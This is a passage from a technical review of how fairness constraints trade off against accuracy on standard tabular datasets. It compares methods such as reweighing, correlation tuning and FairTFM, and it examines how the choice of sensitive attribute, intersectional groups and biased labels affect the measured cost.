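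The methods that lose almost no accuracy also tend to do little to narrow the demographic parity gap. On Adult, FairMask keeps its accuracy but narrows an 18-point gap by only half a point. Adversarial training narrows the gap by 13 points and loses 0.8 points of accuracy, which is a much better result for someone who wants parity, but it widens the gap in error rates.

### Reweighing and learned fair representations

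Reweighing and learned fair representations are at opposite ends of the ranking by Chen and colleagues. Reweighing significantly lowered performance in the fewest cases, 27% across all 11 performance measures, and the drop was large in 10%, compared with 89% for learned fair representations. But learned fair representations significantly improved fairness most often, in 71% of cases.

Chen and colleagues attribute the contrast to the information that learned fair representations remove from the inputs, which reweighing leaves unchanged. That is plausible, but the two methods also leave different fairness gaps. Nobody tuned them to the same allowed gap, so ranking them by accuracy partly favors whichever method changes the predictions least.

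Some of the apparent success of learned fair representations may come from models that predict nearly the same label for everyone. On German credit, the method changed every training label to good credit. Predicting the same label for everyone satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, but the groups' overall error rates then differ by the difference in their base rates. Learned fair representations ranked fifteenth on the difference in overall error rates and second or third on the other three fairness measures, which fits this explanation.

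Which method ranks first depends on the measure. Reweighing most often either improved both fairness and performance or beat the Fairea baseline, doing one or the other in 77% of cases. Fairway most often had the largest lead over that baseline, in 30% of cases compared with 13% for reweighing. Fairway removes ambiguous training examples and then searches for a model that is both accurate and fair. The unconstrained logistic regressions, support vector machines and random forests used the default settings of their software library, so part of Fairway's advantage may come from the search. None of the 17 methods uses Cruz and Hardt's linear program for group thresholds, the strongest competitor in their own tests.

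*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined which groups gain and lose, using the same eight tasks with four types of model and 20 runs each. Reweighing lowered the privileged group's share of favourable predictions from 48.9% to 44.6% on average and raised the other group's from 34.8% to 38.5%, so the gap between these averages shrank from 14 percentage points to 6. All eight methods followed this pattern more often than the reverse.

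Under reweighing, the disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose by 5.5 points, but its false positive rate also rose by 3.8 points, roughly what happens when a model lowers its cut-off. To remedy the privileged group's losses, Chen, Li and colleagues applied MirrorFair only to the disadvantaged group. Overall performance stayed comparable, but the total share of favourable predictions rose by about one point, so a clinic with a fixed number of places couldn't use this approach. It also requires knowing each person's group.

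### Do imbalanced datasets make fairness more expensive?

Chen and colleagues conclude that methods achieve worse trade-offs on datasets where one label is much more common. They base this on results that were best on COMPAS, the most balanced dataset, and worst on Bank Marketing, the least balanced. (In the text they give the share of Bank's larger class as 82.8%, but that is the figure for MEPS. Their table lists 87.3% for Bank.) The five datasets also differ in size, inputs and base rates, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of imbalance. Imbalance also can't explain why the results on Adult differ between sex and race, since the labels are the same.

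Another explanation is that the Fairea baseline is harder to beat on imbalanced data. It would lose about 6 points of accuracy to halve the parity gap on COMPAS (starting from 67%), but only 1.6 on MEPS (starting from 85.9%). A method that halved the gap while losing two points would therefore count as good on COMPAS and poor on MEPS. Methods would look worse on imbalanced datasets even if they lost the same number of points on every dataset.

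Results measured in percentage points don't show a larger accuracy loss on MEPS either. In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) report that XGBoost stayed at 86% accuracy on the 2015 MEPS data while its parity gap by race fell from 4 to 2 points. Because the initial gap was small, this doesn't show that closing a large gap on imbalanced data would reduce accuracy only slightly. It does suggest that the size of the initial gap affects the accuracy loss at least as much as the balance of the labels does.

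### An early warning about comparing datasets

Researchers had already noticed large differences between datasets in 2017. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, compared six datasets, including Adult by gender and COMPAS by race but neither German credit nor MEPS. They defined a "price of fairness". If the unconstrained model has some fairness penalty, and a constraint allows only a fraction α of it, then

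price of fairness(α) = lowest error under the constraint / error of the unconstrained model.

A price of 1.05 means that the error is 5% higher. It doesn't translate into points of accuracy, because the error is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and labels. That difference can grow without any probability crossing the cut-off, in which case accuracy stays the same.

The group version of the penalty compares the scores of people from different groups who have the same label, which makes it closer to equalized odds than to demographic parity. But it adds up the differences before squaring them, so a difference among people with positive labels can cancel an opposite difference among people with negative labels.

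As the fairness constraint tightened, prediction error rose only mildly on COMPAS and steadily on a dataset of law students. One likely reason for the mild rise is that outcomes in COMPAS are hard to predict. Every model in the study approaches the best constant prediction as the constraint tightens, so a model that starts out only slightly better than a constant can lose little accuracy. Berk and colleagues warned that the trade-off is "quite domain-dependent" and said they found no universal rule for choosing between definitions of fairness.

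*Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) plots the trade-off between accuracy and disparity for different methods on Adult, COMPAS and Bank Marketing. No method is best throughout, and the ranking can also depend on which trade-off a developer wants.

### Correlation tuning

Correlation tuning, which Xiao and colleagues introduced, changes the recorded sensitive attribute of some people in the training data. It picks people at random from the privileged group who have the favourable label and records them as members of the other group. Their labels and other inputs stay the same. The basic version continues until the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables, is zero, which happens when both groups have the same base rate. On Adult, the number of men to record as women is

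(high-income men × low-income women − low-income men × high-income women) / all low-income people.

With Zhao and Gordon's base rates of 31.0% and 11.3%, this is about 27% of high-income men, and both base rates in the training data become 24.6%. A second version searches for the share that gives the best combined score on accuracy and several fairness measures. Neither version limits the gap that remains in the predictions, and neither does reweighing.

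Xiao and colleagues tested both versions on Adult, COMPAS, the Taiwanese credit card data and two years of MEPS, but not on German credit. The second version cut the parity gap by an average of 46.9% in relative terms and 4.9 percentage points in absolute terms. In the columns for XGBoost and LightGBM, another form of gradient boosting, the COMPAS and credit card rows were probably swapped, because they show 81% to 82% accuracy on COMPAS and 67% on the credit card data. Those COMPAS figures are best avoided, but the neural network's look normal. With race as the protected attribute, the neural network's accuracy on COMPAS fell from 68% to 67% and its parity gap fell from 18 to 6 percentage points.

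Correlation tuning did less well on Adult when Li and colleagues tested it. The parity gap by sex fell only from 18.1 to 13.3 points, whereas Xiao and colleagues had reduced similar gaps to between 6 and 9 points. The inputs may explain the difference, since Xiao and colleagues used only seven columns of Adult, and their unconstrained models were about two points less accurate than Li's. A model with more inputs can use more columns correlated with sex, and correlation tuning doesn't change those columns.

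### Foundation models trained for fairness

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a very large number of tables. To use it on a new dataset, a developer supplies labelled rows as context, and the model predicts the labels of new rows without further training. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) added a fairness penalty to the advance training. They trained their model, FairTFM, on 300,000 synthetic datasets. In each one, they chose a random column as the sensitive attribute and penalized the model if its internal representation revealed that attribute. Increasing the weight of this penalty reduces the gaps between groups but also lowers accuracy.

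The FairTFM evaluation covers 120 tasks from recent US census surveys and 12 from older datasets. Three of the 12 come from Adult, one from COMPAS and two from German credit. The other six involve diabetes patients, law students and photographs of celebrities, and none uses MEPS. The table gives averages over the 12 tasks, with gaps in percentage points. TabPFN 2.5 is a leading foundation model with no fairness training.

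| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN 2.5 | 79.3% | 9.7 | 10.6 |
| FairTFM, weight 0.7 | 75.2% | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| FairTFM, weight 10 | 73.4% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| FairTFM, weight 25 | 70.8% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| XGBoost | 78.0% | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| XGBoost with exponentiated gradient for parity | 77.7% | 6.2 | 7.5 |

Kenfack and colleagues report that, relative to TabPFN 2.5, a weight of 0.7 reduced accuracy by 5.2%, the parity gap by 49% and the equalized odds gap by 47%. In absolute terms, accuracy fell by 4.1 points, the parity gap by 4.8 and the equalized odds gap by 5.0. FairTFM's equalized odds gaps are identical to its equal opportunity gaps at every weight. That is possible if the groups always differed more in true positive rate than in false positive rate, but it may be a copying error.

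Not all of the 4.1 points are due to fairness, because FairTFM is built on nanoTabPFN, a small, simple network that is weaker than TabPFN 2.5. On ten of the census tasks, Kenfack and colleagues compared FairTFM with a nanoTabPFN trained the same way but without the fairness parts. At a weight of 0.7, the two had very similar accuracy, and FairTFM had smaller gaps. The accuracy cost on those tasks could therefore be close to zero when measured against the same base model.

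FairTFM's practical advantage is that one trained model can serve many tasks, but older methods can still be more accurate at a given parity gap. Using XGBoost with exponentiated gradient for a random 68% of people and FairTFM with a weight of 10 for the rest would give 76.3% accuracy and an average parity gap of at most 4.9 points. That is 1.1 points more accurate than FairTFM with a weight of 0.7. The test may understate what exponentiated gradient can do, because the tolerance setting apparently did not control its parity gap. The gap stayed between 6.2 and 7.2 points whether the tolerance was 0.01 or 0.9.

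### Whether stronger base models have changed the cost

Stronger models start from a higher accuracy, but their gaps are about as wide. On the 12 older tasks, TabICLv2, the most accurate foundation model, reached 79.6% with a parity gap of 10.1 points, while logistic regression reached 78.4% with a gap of 9.9. The loss from a constraint also seems similar. With the second version of correlation tuning on Adult by sex, Xiao and colleagues obtained these rounded figures:

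| Base model | Accuracy | Parity gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82% → 81% | 17 → 6 |
| Neural network | 83% → 82% | 19 → 7 |
| Random forest | 84% → 83% | 18 → 7 |
| XGBoost | 85% → 84% | 18 → 9 |

Each model loses about one point, and XGBoost with correlation tuning is still more accurate than logistic regression without it.

General-purpose language models have not reduced the accuracy lost to fairness constraints on these datasets. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, to make a prediction for each person in Adult from a description, without any examples. It was 83.3% accurate and had a parity gap by sex of 26.2 points, both worse than the average conventional model. Adding fairness methods to GPT-5 and three other language models did not, on average, bring them level with conventional models.

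Li and colleagues also found that earlier studies reported better results for language models partly because their test sets contained equal numbers of examples from each group and label. Switching to test sets with Adult's natural proportions more than doubled the average parity gap.

Kenfack and colleagues did not apply group thresholds to the scores of TabPFN 2.5 or TabICLv2, which is the most useful comparison still missing for tabular foundation models. Cruz and Hardt's results suggest that the most accurate scores are usually the best starting point for thresholding, so these thresholded models would be a stronger baseline for FairTFM than constrained XGBoost.

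## How the cost changes with the sensitive attribute

Most of the results so far define groups by sex on Adult and by race on COMPAS. With the same data and label, the accuracy cost can be several times larger or smaller if a study uses another attribute or divides the same attribute into groups differently.

### The gaps before any constraint

The *FFB* benchmark measures the gaps of a small, unconstrained neural network for several attributes. Each row below shows the mean ± standard deviation over ten runs with different data splits. Gaps are in percentage points.

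| Dataset and attribute | Accuracy | Parity gap | TPR gap | FPR gap (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 85.4% ± 0.3 | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 7.9 ± 2.9 | 6.2 |
| Adult, race | 85.2% ± 0.3 | 12.2 ± 0.7 | 8.8 ± 2.9 | 4.3 |
| COMPAS, race | 67.1% ± 1.1 | 16.8 ± 3.5 | 20.1 ± 4.0 | 9.0 |
| COMPAS, sex | 67.1% ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 2.5 | 11.5 ± 4.7 | 8.1 |
| German credit, age | 75.2% ± 2.2 | 12.2 ± 6.0 | 8.3 ± 6.1 | 9.7 |
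| German credit, recorded sex | 75.4% ± 2.0 | 7.4 ± 4.4 | 2.7 ± 1.8 | 11.7 |

FFB reports a single figure for equalized odds instead of the FPR gap. That figure is consistent with the other columns only if it is the sum of the TPR and FPR gaps, so the last column is that figure minus the TPR gap. If it were the larger of the two gaps, the parity gap on COMPAS by race would have to be at least 25 points, which is more than the table shows.

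On Adult, the parity gap is 4.5 points wider by sex than by race, but the TPR gap is no wider. The parity gap includes the difference in base rates, which is large between men and women, while each error rate is computed only among people with the same label. One attribute can therefore look much worse than another under demographic parity but about the same under equalized odds. On COMPAS, all three gaps are wider by race than by sex.

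The ranking on German credit is less certain. On a test set of 300, even a model that treated both recorded sexes equally would show an average parity gap of about four points by chance, and FFB describes the dataset's gaps as present but highly variable. The ratios of positive rates on German credit are also already above the usual 0.8 threshold, at 0.84 by age and 0.90 by recorded sex, compared with 0.33 by sex and 0.42 by race on Adult.

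Whether a dataset is worth using can depend on the attribute. FFB recommends a larger census dataset, KDDCensus, for fairness tests by sex but not by race, for which the parity gap is only 1.4 points. The attributes also rank differently on newer data than on Adult. On FFB's extract from the American Community Survey, the income task has a parity gap of 9.1 points by sex and 9.8 by race, and the TPR gap is more than three times as wide by race as by sex.

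FFB also tests methods that act during training, but it doesn't publish their accuracy separately for each attribute, so its plots can't show whether parity lowers accuracy more for sex than for race. The main plots pool nine tabular datasets, without COMPAS, after dividing each model's accuracy and gap by those of the unconstrained model. The separate plots for Adult cover only sex. In the pooled results, the best trade-off comes from a penalty on the statistical dependence between predictions and the attribute, which FFB calls HSIC. The results of adversarial training show no clear pattern.

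### The smallest cost for each attribute

For a perfect predictor, parity lowers accuracy by the smaller group's share of the data times the difference in base rates, as explained earlier. Published tables often give the group sizes but not the base rates. A reader can estimate the missing difference from a model's gaps, because

parity gap ≈ b × TPR gap + (1 − b) × FPR gap + (TPR − FPR) × difference in base rates,

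where b is the overall base rate, and TPR and FPR are the model's overall rates. The formula assumes that all the gaps point in the same direction. FFB doesn't list the overall rates, but they follow from its accuracy and its F1 score, a measure that combines precision and TPR. For Adult by sex, the estimate is 19 points, close to the actual 19.7. It is 13 points for Adult by race and 12 for COMPAS by sex.

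The last column of the next table shows the smallest fraction of predictions that must change to close the gap FFB measured. It equals the smaller group's share of the data times the gap, and is reached by changing only that group's predictions.

| Dataset and attribute | Smaller group's share | Difference in base rates | Cost for a perfect predictor | Predictions to change in FFB's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
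| Adult, sex | 32.7% | 19.7 points | 6.4 points | 5.5% |
| Adult, race | 9.8% | about 13 points | about 1.2 points | 1.2% |
| COMPAS, race | 40% | 13 points | 5.3 points | 6.7% |
| COMPAS, sex | 19% | about 12 points | about 2.2 points | 2.6% |
| German credit, age | 19% | 14.9 points | 2.8 points | 2.3% |
| German credit, recorded sex | 31% | 7.5 points | 2.3 points | 2.3% |

Parity by sex should therefore reduce accuracy more than parity by race on Adult, and less on COMPAS. The 9.8% share for race on Adult comes from FFB's ratio of group sizes, which is consistent with comparing only White and Black people. If the smaller group were everyone who isn't White, its share would be 14%. Parity by race would then reduce accuracy by at most 4.0 points, even if nobody in that group had a high income, compared with 6.4 points for sex.

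On German credit, the parity gap by age is two thirds wider than the gap by recorded sex, but closing either one takes about the same number of changed predictions. The younger group is smaller, which offsets its wider gap. (The groups by sex are unreliable because of the coding error described earlier.)

On MEPS, the base rate for non-White people is 0.49 times the rate for White people, and 17.2% of people overall have a positive label. If White people make up between 30% and 60% of the rows, demographic parity by race would lower a perfect predictor's accuracy by between 4.1 and 5.9 points. The real models that Narla tested on MEPS start with a parity gap of only 7 to 9 points, so they should lose much less accuracy.

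This predicted order is hard to check against measured losses, because studies rarely apply the same method to two attributes and report both losses in points. On German credit, projected boosting lost about one point of accuracy when the sensitive attribute was recorded sex, and FairContrast lost half a point when it was age. This is the opposite of the predicted order, but the methods differ and both losses are too uncertain for such a small difference to be meaningful.

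### Why parity is cheap for a small group

Overall accuracy counts every person once, so a change that affects only a small group can have little effect on it. Suppose a developer closes the 12.2-point gap by race on Adult by changing only the smaller group's predictions. About one in eight members of that group would get a different prediction, but they are only 1.2% of all people. If every changed prediction went from right to wrong, the group's accuracy would fall by 12.2 points and overall accuracy by 1.2.

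The most accurate way to reach parity also moves the smaller group's cut-off much further than the larger group's. With FFB's racial groups, the smaller group's cut-off would move about nine times as far, for example from 0.50 to 0.41 while the larger group's rises from 0.50 to 0.51.

Whether this helps the smaller group depends on what a positive prediction means. On Adult, its members get more predictions of high income. On COMPAS, women are the smaller group, and models flag them less often than men as likely to be rearrested. Equalizing the rates with the least loss of accuracy therefore mostly means flagging more women. Closing the 13.4-point gap that way would change at most 2.6% of all predictions, but more than one woman in eight would be newly flagged, and many of them would not have been rearrested.

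A small drop in overall accuracy is weak evidence that a constraint is harmless to the people it affects. If a group makes up 1% of the data, a 50-point change in its positive rate can lower overall accuracy by only half a point. Studies that compare sensitive attributes should therefore report accuracy within each group as well as overall.

### How the results of existing methods differ by attribute

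Chen and colleagues compared 17 methods. On Adult, 15% of cases were poor trade-offs when the sensitive attribute was sex, compared with 8% when it was race. In a poor trade-off, the method narrowed the gap but did worse than the Fairea baseline.

This agrees with the predicted order, but the percentages combine five measures of performance with three of fairness, so they don't translate into points of accuracy. The size of the smaller group may also explain much of the result. Halving any gap with Fairea's method loses half of the model's lead in accuracy over a constant prediction, which on Adult is about five points for both attributes. A more careful method can halve FFB's parity gap by changing 2.7% of predictions for sex and 0.6% for race, so it has much more room to beat Fairea's baseline for race than for sex.

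The best method also differed by attribute. The next table shows how often each method had the best trade-off across 105 combinations of model and measures. Ties count for every method involved, so the percentages for one attribute can add up to more than 100%.

| Dataset and attribute | Most often best | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Prejudice Remover and one version of the reject option, 20% each | Adversarial training and Fairway, 15% each |
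| Adult, race | Disparate impact remover, 46% | Adversarial training, 23% |
| COMPAS, sex | Optimized pre-processing, 77% | Disparate impact remover, 50% |
| COMPAS, race | Fairway, 66% | Adversarial training, 63% |
| German credit, recorded sex | Meta fair classifier, 63% | Fairway, 61% |
| German credit, age | Meta fair classifier, 67% | One version of the reject option, 48% |

Adversarial training was best or tied for best in 63% of combinations on COMPAS when the sensitive attribute was race, but in none when it was sex. Prejudice Remover led on Adult when the attribute was sex, but never came first when it was race. A developer therefore can't assume that a method chosen for one attribute will suit another.

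The loss of accuracy may differ between sensitive attributes partly because they overlap with different inputs. Madhavan and Wadhwa (2020), in *Fairness-Aware Learning with Prejudice Free Representations*, train a model to predict the sensitive attribute, remove the input that helps it most, and repeat until the model predicts the attribute poorly enough. On Adult, hiding race removed mostly indicators for particular countries of origin. At the same setting, hiding sex removed age, weekly working hours and most categories of marital status, which are all useful for predicting income. A method that hides information about sex therefore removes more of the information useful for predicting income.

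### Where a study draws the boundaries

Age has no natural division into two groups. Studies of German credit usually compare people over 25 with everyone else, which makes the younger group small, with a much lower base rate. A higher cut-off would add older people to that group and reduce the difference in base rates.

Suppose a study also counted the 310 next-oldest borrowers as young, and they had the same base rate as the rest of the people over 25. The two groups would then have 500 people each, with base rates of 67.1% and 72.8%. The dataset would look fairer because the difference would shrink from 14.9 points to 5.7. But the smaller group's share would rise from 19% to 50%, so demographic parity would still reduce a perfect predictor's accuracy by 2.8 points. The wider definition would also protect people under 25 less, because a lender could satisfy the constraint by approving more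 people in their early thirties and no more people under 25.

The same problem arises when a study merges racial groups. AIF360's version of MEPS has only two racial groups, while the larger extract that Cruz and Hardt use separates Hispanic people from other non-White people. If a model selected 10% of White people, 5% of Hispanic people and 15% of a third group the same size as the Hispanic group, merging the last two groups would hide a gap of ten percentage points, because their combined rate would also be 10%.

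Splitting a group either widens the difference between the highest and lowest rates or leaves it unchanged, because the original group's rate lies between the rates of its parts. In Cruz and Hardt's tests on newer census data, the equalized odds gap was 0.38 with four racial groups and 0.16 with two. The larger gap doesn't mean that the model with four groups treated anyone worse. But allowing the same gap is a stricter constraint with four groups, so the smallest possible loss of accuracy is at least as large as with two if the model's inputs stay the same.

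Sampling noise also adds more to the measured gap when there are more groups. If every group has the same true rate and the same standard error, the measured gap averages about 1.1 standard errors for two groups and 2.1 for four. Part of any increase in the gap from adding groups is therefore due to sampling noise.

On COMPAS, the gap can change considerably with the definition of race. The models below all predict rearrest within two years with 67% to 69% accuracy.

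| Racial groups compared | Study and model | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups | FFB, neural network | 17 points |
| Black and White defendants | Jiang and Dobriban, neural network | 28 points |
| Four groups with at least 30 test records | Narla, logistic regression | 39 points |
| All six recorded groups | Narla, logistic regression | 55 points |

The models and inputs differ, so how the groups are defined doesn't explain the whole range. But the last two rows come from the same predictions and differ only in whether the gap includes the seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant.

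These eight people have an even larger effect on equalized odds, because an error rate calculated from one person is either 0% or 100%. For gradient boosting before any constraint, Narla measured an equalized odds gap of 1.000, the highest possible value. Without the two small groups, the gap was 0.296. The remaining 1,227 people are more than 99% of the test set, so excluding the other eight could change accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

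A larger dataset doesn't solve the problem if some groups remain tiny. Narla's census test set has 20,000 people, but only five are in the Alaska Native category and 25 in the combined American Indian and Alaska Native category. With all groups included, the parity constraint appeared to widen gradient boosting's gap from 0.302 to 0.373. Among groups with at least 30 people, it narrowed the gap from 0.302 to 0.078.

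A minimum group size makes the measurement more reliable, but it leaves people in smaller groups out of the assessment. Even in a group of 30, one changed prediction moves the group's rate by about three percentage points. An evaluator could pool several years of data for small groups, or report their rates separately with uncertainty intervals. Merging a small group with a larger one makes the rate more stable but hides how the model treats the small group.

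### What correcting one attribute does to another

A fairness constraint on sex doesn't limit the gap between racial groups. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested 11 methods for improving fairness with four types of model on five datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and two years of MEPS. They corrected for bias on one attribute at a time, repeated each experiment 20 times, and used three fairness metrics to measure the effect on the other attribute.

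On average, the gap for the other attribute widened in 57.5% of combinations. A method with no real effect on that attribute would widen the gap about half of the time by chance. The increase was statistically significant and large in 29.1% of combinations, which is stronger evidence of a real effect.

The results vary greatly by method, and they also vary by dataset. Fair-SMOTE, which adds artificial training examples until the groups and labels are balanced, widened the other gap in 88.3% of combinations. The reject option did so in 85.0%, and equalized-odds label flipping did so in only 22.5%.

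| Dataset | Correcting sex widened the gap by race | Correcting race widened the gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 44.7% | 56.8% |
| COMPAS | 40.9% | 33.3% |
| MEPS, 2015 | 74.2% | 64.4% |
| MEPS, 2016 | 48.5% | 51.5% |

Chen, Sarro and colleagues propose that the harm is smaller when membership of the two privileged groups is positively correlated. If both attributes divided people identically, correcting one would correct the other. Across their ten pairs of dataset and attribute, the correlation between this overlap and the share of widened gaps is −0.64. The evidence is thin because both attributes of a dataset have the same overlap, so the ten pairs provide only five distinct values. The two years of MEPS also have almost identical overlaps but very different results.

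Their explanation for the reject option is more convincing. The method changes predictions near the cut-off, where non-White men and White women are likely to be because they belong to one privileged group and one disadvantaged group. Correcting for sex takes favourable predictions from non-White men and gives them to White women.

This example starts from four favourable rates that Chen, Sarro and colleagues use to illustrate their measure. The four subgroups are the same size, and all numbers are percentages or percentage points.

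| | White men | Non-White men | White women | Non-White women | Gap by sex | Gap by race | Largest subgroup gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Change only the two middle subgroups | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Raise both groups of women equally | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Equalize sex and race separately | 50 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

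The models in the second and third rows both satisfy parity by sex exactly, but one triples the gap by race and the other leaves it unchanged. The model in the last row satisfies parity for both attributes, yet White women and non-White men still have a much lower rate than the other two subgroups, which the separate gaps by sex and race don't show.

### Correcting two attributes at once

To detect such cases, a study can treat every combination of sex and race as its own group. The intersectional gap is then the difference between the highest and lowest subgroup rates. *Fair mapping* (Gambs, 2022) applies this approach to the training data. It combines the attributes into one and transforms the other subgroups' data to resemble that of the most favoured subgroup.

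Combining sensitive attributes produces small groups. On German credit, 19% of people are 25 or under, and 31% have the code that studies usually interpret as female. If age and sex were independent, a test set of 300 would contain about 18 people in both groups, so changing one prediction would move that subgroup's positive prediction rate by more than five percentage points.

When Chen, Sarro and colleagues applied the 11 methods to both attributes together, the results ranged from consistent improvement to consistent harm. MAAT narrowed the intersectional gaps in 98.3% of combinations, reweighing in 90.0%, and the reject option in only 6.7%. The table shows the average change in the intersectional parity gap and the accuracy cost, both in percentage points.

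| Method | Change in intersectional parity gap | Accuracy cost, one attribute | Accuracy cost, two attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | −3.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MAAT | −4.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| FairMask | −3.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Prejudice Remover | −5.6 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Equalized-odds label flipping | −3.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Reject option | +10.4 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Average of all 11 methods | not reported | 1.8 | 2.0 |

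Correcting for a second attribute lowers accuracy by only another 0.2 points on average. Chen, Sarro and colleagues conclude that developers can correct for several attributes while maintaining accuracy. But the methods leave gaps of different sizes, and most of the intersectional gap usually remains. MAAT reduces it by 29% on average and reweighing by 20%. The small additional loss is therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy a model would lose by equalizing all four subgroups.

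Adding constraints for a second attribute can't lower the theoretical cost. Yet label flipping and the reject option lost slightly less accuracy with two attributes than with one, which suggests that they enforced the constraint less effectively or that the difference is noise. Madhavan and Wadhwa report a similar result on Adult. When their method removed both the inputs related to race and those related to sex, accuracy was between the levels reached by removing each set alone, although a model with fewer inputs would normally be less accurate than either.

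Chen, Sarro and colleagues also warn that accuracy alone can hide the effect of a second attribute. The loss in accuracy barely changes, but the average loss in macro F1 (the mean of the two classes' F1 scores) rises from 0.7 points with one attribute to 1.3 with two. Most of that increase comes from Prejudice Remover, whose loss grows from 2.3 to 7.4 points. The second attribute adds only about 0.2 points on average across the other ten methods, so the near-doubling isn't a general result of correcting for two attributes.

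## Whether accuracy against the recorded labels is the right yardstick

In every accuracy figure so far, a prediction is correct if it matches the recorded label. If the labels are wrong more often for one group than for another, a constrained model can make more correct decisions even though its measured accuracy falls. The usual reply is that the groups may really differ, in which case the loss is real. Accuracy figures can't show which is true, so the answer depends on what each label measures.

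### What the four labels record

The label in COMPAS records rearrest, but a court wants to know about reoffending. Nobody observes all crime, and police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) argues that the errors in rearrest as a measure of reoffending are therefore correlated with race. It also cites evidence that arrest rates for violent offences vary with race, so using only violent crime doesn't solve the problem.

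The inputs have a similar fault. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, who worked as a public defender in New Orleans. She said that three past arrests revealed little about a Black man there, because police arrested Black men for trivial things all the time, but were a bad sign for a white man.

The follow-up period and the sample cause further errors. The two-year window includes arrests after the original case had closed, although courts use such tools for decisions before trial. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* explains that the published rearrest rate is too high because ProPublica applied its two-year cut-off date to people without a rearrest but not to people with one. Detention also hides outcomes, since police can rearrest only people a court has released.

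Bao and colleagues advise against using COMPAS as a generic test of fairness methods and recommend well-designed simulations instead. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts their concerns but still reports COMPAS results, purely as a technical comparison with an earlier method. The accuracy losses measured on COMPAS are likewise useful only for technical comparison. They show how well a method reproduces arrest records under a fairness constraint. This differs from how many defendants a court would misjudge, which also depends on the judges, who often ignore the scores.

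In German credit, the label records whether a borrower repaid on time, which is close to what a lender wants to know. The main problem is that the bank has no repayment record for people it turned away, which *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) describes as the selective labels problem. Suppose the bank accepted only the safest applicants aged 25 or under but most of the older ones. The recorded difference in repayment between the age groups would then understate the difference among all applicants. If the bank had been more lenient with younger people, the data would overstate it.

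A common correction weights each borrower by one divided by their chance of getting a loan, so someone with a 10% chance counts as ten people. A few such borrowers can make the results very unstable. German credit also has no records of rejected applicants from which to estimate those chances.

The label in MEPS records how much care people used, which may differ from how much they needed. Someone with an untreated illness who can't afford a doctor counts as a low user. A model that predicted this label perfectly would direct extra care management to people who already get a lot of care.

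Non-White people in MEPS are about half as likely as White people to be high users, meaning they use at least ten units of care. If high need were equally common in both groups, non-White people with high needs would have to be about half as likely as White people with high needs to reach that threshold. Unequal access may explain some of the gap in use, but so may age, since the White population of the United States is older on average. *Don't Throw it Away!* counts a label as biased if it depends statistically on the sensitive attribute. That definition fits only if the true outcome is equally common in both groups, which nobody has established for MEPS.

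Adult is different because its label is based on each person's reported income. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) states that similar labels in newer US census data have no label bias, although the data have other biases. The weakness of Adult's label is its arbitrary income cut-off.

### How the income cut-off changes the cost

In 1994, an income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile in the United States overall, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) points out that almost all Black people and women in Adult therefore have a negative label, which makes them easy to classify. Its logistic regression was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women, but predicting a low income for every woman would be about 89% accurate.

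Ding and colleagues rebuilt Adult from the original survey, which gives each person's actual income, and varied the income cut-off from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each cut-off, they trained gradient boosting and enforced demographic parity with three methods: learned fair representations, exponentiated gradient and post-processing. Parity lowered accuracy much more at cut-offs near $25,000 than at those near $50,000, and the same was true of equal opportunity.

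One likely reason is that the median income was $26,000. A cut-off near the median divides people about evenly, so a constant prediction is right only about half the time, and a good model has more accuracy to lose before it does no better than that. The settings may also matter, because Ding and colleagues tuned the learned fair representations method only at the $50,000 cut-off. Still, the small losses measured on Adult depend partly on the choice of cut-off, even if every recorded income is correct.

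The loss also varies by place. Ding and colleagues repeated the test in each US state with ACSIncome, the modern replacement for Adult. Enforcing parity by post-processing lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in some states and by nearly five in others. A model that satisfied parity in one state often violated it in another, but models that satisfied it on 2014 data continued to do so on data up to 2018.

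They also compared one national model with a separate model for each state. The gap here is the White rate of positive predictions minus the Black rate, in percentage points.

| | Accuracy, unconstrained → parity | Accuracy cost | Gap, unconstrained → parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national model | 81.7% → 79.2% | 2.5 points | 17.7 → 0.3 |
| A model for each state | 82.8% → 80.2% | 2.6 points | 16.9 → −0.6 |

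Separate models raise accuracy equally with or without a constraint, so the accuracy lost to the constraint hardly changes. Some of that loss is probably avoidable. If Black people make up about a tenth of the two groups combined, as they do in Adult, a developer could close the national gap by changing 1.8% of predictions, which would lower accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points.

### How biased labels can hide a gain

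Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in each group are qualified. Past assessors labeled everyone in group A correctly but labeled 20 of the qualified people in group B as unqualified. A model that reproduces the recorded labels perfectly is 100% accurate against them but only 90% accurate against the applicants' actual qualifications.

To satisfy demographic parity, the employer accepts another 20 people from group B. All of them have a negative recorded label, so measured accuracy falls to 90%. The effect on true accuracy depends on how many of those labels are wrong.

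| The 20 extra people accepted | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
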